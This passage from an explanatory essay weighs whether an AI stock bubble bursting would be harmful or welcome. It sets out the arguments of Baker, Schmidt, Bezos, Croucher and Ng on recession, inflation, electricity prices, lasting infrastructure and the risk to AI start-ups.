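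*Agreements Have a Clock* divides an AI developer's compute between serving customers, improving its models and making them safe. A developer short of money might give more to customers and less to both kinds of research. A slump could therefore delay both dangerous capabilities and the work on controlling them.

The capability claim is partly about what AI will soon be able to do, so a crash could make it truer. If enough investors stopped funding AI because they thought it had reached its limits, progress would slow, and the slowdown would seem to prove them right.

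### Would a burst be welcome?

Baker thinks most people would eventually benefit if the AI bubble burst, and on 23 November 2026 he called the plunge in AI shares "a good beginning". He accepts that the first effect would be a recession and higher unemployment.

Baker argues that too little spending causes unemployment and too much causes inflation. The boom has sharply raised spending by the rich, and he cites an analysis by Moody's in which the richest fifth of Americans accounted for all the growth in consumer spending over a year. When the bubble bursts, he expects their spending to fall sharply, which would let the government raise everybody else's without causing inflation. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates, which helps people buy homes, and Congress can spend more on health care, education and childcare.

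*The AI Bubble and Counterfeit Money* (Baker) responds to readers who accused Baker of hoping for the economy to fail. Baker argues that wealth from overpriced shares works like undetected counterfeit money. It creates jobs while the printing lasts, but it also lets its owners bid up house prices and buy political influence. He adds that data centres raise electricity prices and use builders who could be putting up homes.

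The complaint about counterfeit wealth is a claim about prices, and it applies only if the shares are overpriced, as Baker acknowledges when he says he may have misidentified the bubble. The complaint about electricity doesn't depend on share prices or profits, because a data centre uses the same power either way. If AI shares fell but the building continued, households would still face the higher bills.

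The plan also depends on what the government does after the crash. Baker concedes that Congress did too little after the dot-com and housing crashes, though he calls the obstacle political, not economic. Interest rates were also an obstacle in the autumn of 2026, because the Federal Reserve was raising them. A burst might ease that problem by reducing demand. Bailey said in July that a burst would probably lead to a change in British interest rates, according to CoStar News' *Popping of 'AI bubble' would trigger interest rates response, governor warns* (2026). The Bank of England also thinks AI companies' borrowing may be pushing up interest rates around the world, so less borrowing could make mortgages cheaper.

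Schmidt, by contrast, welcomes bubbles because they direct huge sums into new technology and infrastructure that society goes on using. "Bubbles are great. May the bubbles continue," he told Thornhill. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos made a similar case in October 2025, distinguishing industrial bubbles from purely financial ones. He cited the 1990s biotechnology boom, in which many investors lost money but companies developed life-saving drugs.

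The railways and the optical fibre of the 1990s support this view, though the short lives of AI chips count against it. But some of what the boom pays for does not wear out. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, and a published method or an open-weight model would still be usable if its maker went bankrupt.

Bezos and Schmidt also count the benefits to society without saying much about who bears the losses. Croucher warns that a long crash would hit retirement accounts, and that a fall in valuations would do far more damage if it turned into a credit crisis. Slower spending could prevent some of this damage. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager quoted by Croucher, expects it to make the boom last longer.

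Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs a fund that backs AI start-ups, fears that a crash would hit the wrong companies. In *Understanding the AI Bubble*, written in late 2025, he divides the industry into applications, data centres for answering users' requests, and data centres for training models. He thinks applications get too little investment and that the industry still needs more data centres for answering requests. If companies build too many of those, he expects somebody to use the spare capacity cheaply. He sees the greatest risk in training, because open-weight rivals may take the profits.

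Ng worries that a collapse in training could turn investors against everything called AI, although he doesn't expect it to happen. A profitable start-up that uses AI to process invoices might then lose its funding because other companies had built too many data centres. Ng has an interest in the argument because his fund would suffer, but the danger is real, and it would come from investors acting on the second faulty inference.
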